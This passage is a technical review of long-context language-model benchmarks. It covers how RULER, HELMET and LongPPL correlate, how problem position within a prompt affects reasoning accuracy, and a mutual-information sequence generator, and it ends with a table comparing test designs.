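If different tests measured unrelated abilities, a change in a model's design might raise its score on one and lower it on another. In August 2026, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, compared three measures on 26 transformers with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

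- RULER, with its synthetic tasks.
- HELMET, which adds tasks such as answering questions, ranking documents and learning from examples in the prompt.
- LongPPL, a form of perplexity that counts only the words that depend on distant context.

All the models had the same tokenizer, training data and learning-rate schedule. Each trained on 140 billion tokens in short sequences and then on 10 billion tokens in sequences of 64,000. Only details of the design differed:

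- whether the model rescales the queries and keys that determine attention, and where it applies other normalisation
- how many attention heads share the same keys and values
- whether three out of four layers can attend only to the last 4,096 tokens
- whether the short training sequences had 4,096 or 8,192 tokens

Depending on these details, HELMET scores on texts of 32,000 tokens ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Limiting the attention window lowered the score by about 1 point in a model without shared keys and values, but by an average of 9 points in models with them.

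Bertsch and colleagues report that the three measures correlate closely, but they give no coefficients. Correlations calculated from the individual scores at 32,000 tokens are 0.94 between RULER and HELMET, −0.90 between RULER and LongPPL, and −0.80 between HELMET and LongPPL. The negative signs are expected because lower LongPPL is better. These figures exclude one model whose RULER scores are identical to another's, probably by mistake. Including it lowers the correlation between RULER and HELMET to about 0.85.

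RULER tracks broader tasks well, which supports using it to compare similar transformers, but this agreement may not extend to other kinds of model. The 26 models differ in ways that mostly affect attention, and a single weakness in attention could lower all three scores together. A state space model could have a different weakness that affects only some of the scores.

Tests on short texts were much less useful for predicting HELMET scores. The average result on 16 standard benchmarks before long-text training explained only 17% of the variation in HELMET scores afterwards.

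### Where the problem stands in the text

Needle tests usually vary the depth of the needle, but reasoning tests rarely vary the position of the problem. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 long-text benchmarks in May 2026 and found that none controlled the position of a reasoning problem together with the length and content of the surrounding text.

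They therefore placed school-level mathematics problems in the middle or at the end of a long prompt. The rest of the prompt consisted of other mathematics problems with solutions, similar problems without solutions, or unrelated prose. Each score in the table is the percentage of 50 problems answered correctly.

| Model | Solved problems, 64,000 tokens: end | Middle | Unsolved problems, 8,000 tokens: end | Middle |
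|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96 | 8 | 98 | 22 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 68 | 100 | 44 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90 | 56 | 90 | 64 |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98 | 98 | 94 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 96 | 100 | 68 |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98 | 92 | 94 | 40 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 78 |

A ninth model, Qwen 2.5-7B, scored 94% when the question came at the end of 64,000 tokens of solved problems and 0% when it came in the middle. A test that always puts the question last would not detect this drop.

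Distance alone doesn't explain these failures. In 64,000-token prompts with unrelated prose, MiMo-v2-Flash did slightly better when the problem was in the middle than at the end, although the problem was just as far from the answer. Kimi k2.5 scored 92% when the problem was in the middle of a long prompt with solved problems, but only 40% in the middle of a much shorter prompt with unsolved ones. Qwen was the main exception, losing about 30 points at 64,000 tokens even with unrelated prose.

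Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle of the prompt were correct answers to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% for problems at the end. The models may have answered the wrong problem. The last problem is a natural one to answer when the prompt is full of unsolved problems, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this kind of interference from a weakness at the middle position.

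Another of their experiments supports the interference explanation for some models. When the target problem appeared twice in the middle, Kimi k2.5's score rose from 40% to 92%, even though neither copy was near the end. The repetition may have helped the model identify which problem mattered. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 4 points from the same change.

### Setting the statistics of the dependencies

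The tests described so far control distance by moving particular objects or sentences. In *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force*, Prothmann, Gadepally and colleagues (2025) describe a generator that instead controls how much information distant parts of a sequence share.

The measure is mutual information, or how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The generator builds sequences from layers of correlated Gaussian variables, whose mutual information can be calculated exactly. For two single variables with correlation ρ, it is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). Users adjust the local correlations and how much each layer reuses from the one before.

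The generator can reproduce two patterns found in human language. The information shared by two words falls as a power of the distance between them. The information shared by two neighbouring blocks of text grows as a power of their length. If that exponent is one half, blocks four times as long share twice as much information.

Measuring only pairs of positions can miss a dependency. Suppose a sequence begins with two random bits and ends with a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Neither of the first two bits alone gives any information about the last, but together they determine it. The two circles in Pathfinder are a similar case.

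How the information shared between two blocks grows with block length matters for models with a fixed-size state, because everything such a model retains about the first block has to fit into that state when the second begins. A large enough state will always be sufficient if the shared information stays constant, but if it keeps growing, it will eventually exceed the capacity of any fixed state. A transformer, by contrast, keeps the earlier elements available. The generator can produce both cases, so it could show where a given design starts to fail.

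Prothmann and colleagues report that models that do well when the amount of shared information stays constant can struggle when it grows in proportion to length. They give no figures and list the paper on the benchmark, L2Bench, as still in preparation, so the design is promising but has little published evidence yet.

### Comparing the designs

The table compares the main tests on the points that determine what a failure could mean.

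| Test | Control of distance | Linked steps | Distractors | Trained on the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | Sets path length | 5, 8 or 13 links between paddles | A second main path and shorter paths | Yes |
| Circuit task, Hong and colleagues | Not set separately | One per dot | Other wires, without crossings | No |
| Swirl | Keeps path length fixed | Eight dots | Neighbouring turns at three spacings | No |
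| TraversalBench | Sets winding and number of corners | One per corner | Crossings and nearby lines | No |
| Needle in a haystack | Sets text length and needle position | One | Optional similar facts | No |
| Variable tracking | Sets text length | Four by default | Optional extra chains | No |
| Position test, Zhang and colleagues | Sets text length and problem position | Depends on the problem | Three types of surrounding text | No |
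| Gaussian generator | Sets how shared information changes with distance and length | No separate steps | None added | Intended for comparing designs and for pretraining |

Variable tracking separates distance from the number of steps most cleanly. A researcher can add filler while keeping the number of hops at four, or add hops while keeping the text the same length. If the task included a second chain and penalized wrong names, it would also require the model to follow the links. Pathfinder can't separate distance from the number of steps as easily, because a path with more paddles is also longer.

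A prompted model can fail for reasons unrelated to tracing, such as misunderstanding the question. Hong and colleagues checked for this with the single line, which both smaller models traced almost perfectly. But a model that understands the task may still fail only because it hasn't been trained on it. Training one of these vision-language models on loosely wound spirals and testing it on tight ones would show whether training is enough, and whether the model had learned to follow the line.
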